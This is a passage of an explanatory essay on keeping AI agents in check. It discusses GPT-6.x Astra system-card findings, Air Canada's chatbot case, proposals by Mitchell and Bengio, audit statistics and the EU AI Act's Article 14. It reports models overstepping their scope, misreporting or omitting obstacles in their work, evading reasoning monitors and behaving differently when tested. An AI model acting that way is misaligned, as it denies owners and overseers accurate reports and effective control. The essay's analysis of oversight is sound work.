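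OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as safer when users ask an agent for help with something harmful, such as fraud. Both claims can be true, because nobody asked for the attacks in the institute's test. A model can become better at refusing harmful requests while becoming more likely to overstep during a legitimate task.

### Staying within scope

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness" when it meets an obstacle, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but did not stay within its scope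 or report its work reliably enough.

Suppose a shop's AI agent is ordering bread and the bakery's website rejects its password. The shop's owner wants the agent to telephone the bakery or ask her for help. It could instead give up, or overstep by logging in with her personal account. Training that rewards only the delivery of bread won't teach an agent to avoid using her account, because that also gets the bread delivered.

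GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agents' work. This suggests that OpenAI dealt with the faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not make the new model much better at staying within scope than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

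The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. An owner might read that the agent had renewed the shop's insurance and never learn that the insurer had refused to cover flooding. Such omissions make the work harder to check afterwards, because the reviewer usually starts from the agent's report.

Monitoring has a similar problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test scores are a poorer guide to how it will behave in a shop.

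All of these incidents arose in testing, training or limited internal use, and ITPro notes that the incidents involving rogue agents came largely from companies' own evaluations rather than customers' use. Tests often push agents towards their limits, and researchers may deliberately remove safeguards, so a rate such as 29.2% is a poor guide to how often an agent in an office would overstep. But OpenAI probably watches its experiments more closely than most firms watch their agents, so similar behaviour in ordinary use might go unnoticed. Tests can also affect people other than those running them, as happened with Hugging Face.

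### Why consciousness does not settle the matter

Explaining these incidents doesn't require knowing whether the agents felt anything. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal and has network access may reach a system it shouldn't, whether or not it experiences frustration. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still act against what the person intended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Proving that an agent does or doesn't have experiences would therefore not establish whether it is safe.

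If an agent could suffer, its owner might have a moral reason to be careful how she used it or switched it off. She would still have to pay the suppliers it ordered from and compensate the customers it misled.

Air Canada tried to avoid that conclusion in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama likewise opened an investigation into OpenAI, not its agents.

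It can be harder to say who is responsible for an agent. A shop's agent might run on one company's model and another company's harness, and follow the shopkeeper's instructions. Ferreira distinguishes the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the owner, who keeps it running. The principal can revoke the agent's mandate, meaning its authority to act for her, and the owner can shut it down. He argues that every agent should have an identifiable owner with effective power to shut it down.

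The power to revoke an agent's mandate and the power to cut off its access may belong to different parties. If a shopkeeper revokes her agent's mandate on a Saturday night, the agent has no right to buy anything more. But if it still has her bank login, and the software company that can cut off its access is closed until Monday, it may go on ordering stock. To enforce her decision, she needs a way to cut off its access herself.

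### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In the 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risk to people rises as people hand over more control. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run new code beyond limits that people have set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people averted disaster by checking the warning against other sources.

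One reply is that less autonomy also has drawbacks. A person who must approve every step slows the work and may approve steps without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues can answer that they oppose only the highest level of autonomy, and that agents with partial autonomy would keep many of the benefits.

The attack on their own employer the following year supports their fear of agents acting beyond their limits. But the limits OpenAI had set on its agents failed; it had not decided to give them full autonomy. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would therefore also have to specify how well developers must contain less autonomous ones, and how they should prove it.

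Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposes avoiding agents where possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it or pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system could help researchers directly, or act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking any whose risk exceeds a threshold.

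The guardrail's threshold would have to take account of the length of the run. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. If an agent took 1,000 actions just below that threshold, and the risks were independent, the chance of serious harm during the run would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A guardrail for long runs would therefore need to judge whole sequences, or use a much stricter threshold for each action.

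Critics also point out that a system that answers questions well can become an agent if someone puts it in a loop, asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design would not stop people from building dangerous agents by other means. The design also doesn't give the shop's owner what she wants, since she would still have to place every order herself. It would suit research better, where people already want to choose the direction themselves.

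A third approach is to give agents more authority gradually, as firms do with new employees. An owner might first let the agent reorder milk while she checks a sample of its orders, and later let it choose suppliers. She would set its level of autonomy separately for each kind of decision, and could withdraw it for any of them. Ferreira adds that the record should include occasions when the agent deliberately did nothing, so the owner can see whether it noticed a problem and chose to wait.

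Gradual delegation can rely on audits only if there are enough of them. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its decisions, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 checks without finding a serious mistake. For a rate below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000. This approach therefore suits frequent, minor decisions much better than rare, major ones such as signing a lease.

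A clean record may also stop being relevant when conditions change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An agent that has bought stock well for a year might never have faced a serious shortage, and a new model could behave differently from the one the owner audited. She would have to repeat at least some checks with each update, which is a real burden when companies release new models every few months.

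Gradual delegation fits current agents best of the three proposals, because the agents' reliability varies so much across kinds of work. It does little to address a single catastrophic failure, the danger that worries Mitchell and Bengio most, because an auditor can't learn from a long series of such failures. Strict limits on access and bans on some uses make more sense for that danger.

### The European Union's duty of human oversight

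The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
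- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its decisions
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

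The list covers uses, so autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk. An agent that selects job applicants or decides whom to dismiss would probably fall within the list, while one that only orders stock probably would not. The agent that managed the café in Stockholm advertised for staff, so a similar agent could come under the Act for that part of its work.

Rules requiring human oversight may not be enough. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight those policies expect of them. He also warned that a nominal human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this criticism, since it requires effective oversight and mentions over-reliance on a system's output. But it sets no limit on how many agents one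 person may oversee, so regulators will have to decide whether one trained employee with a stop button can effectively oversee 16 agents.
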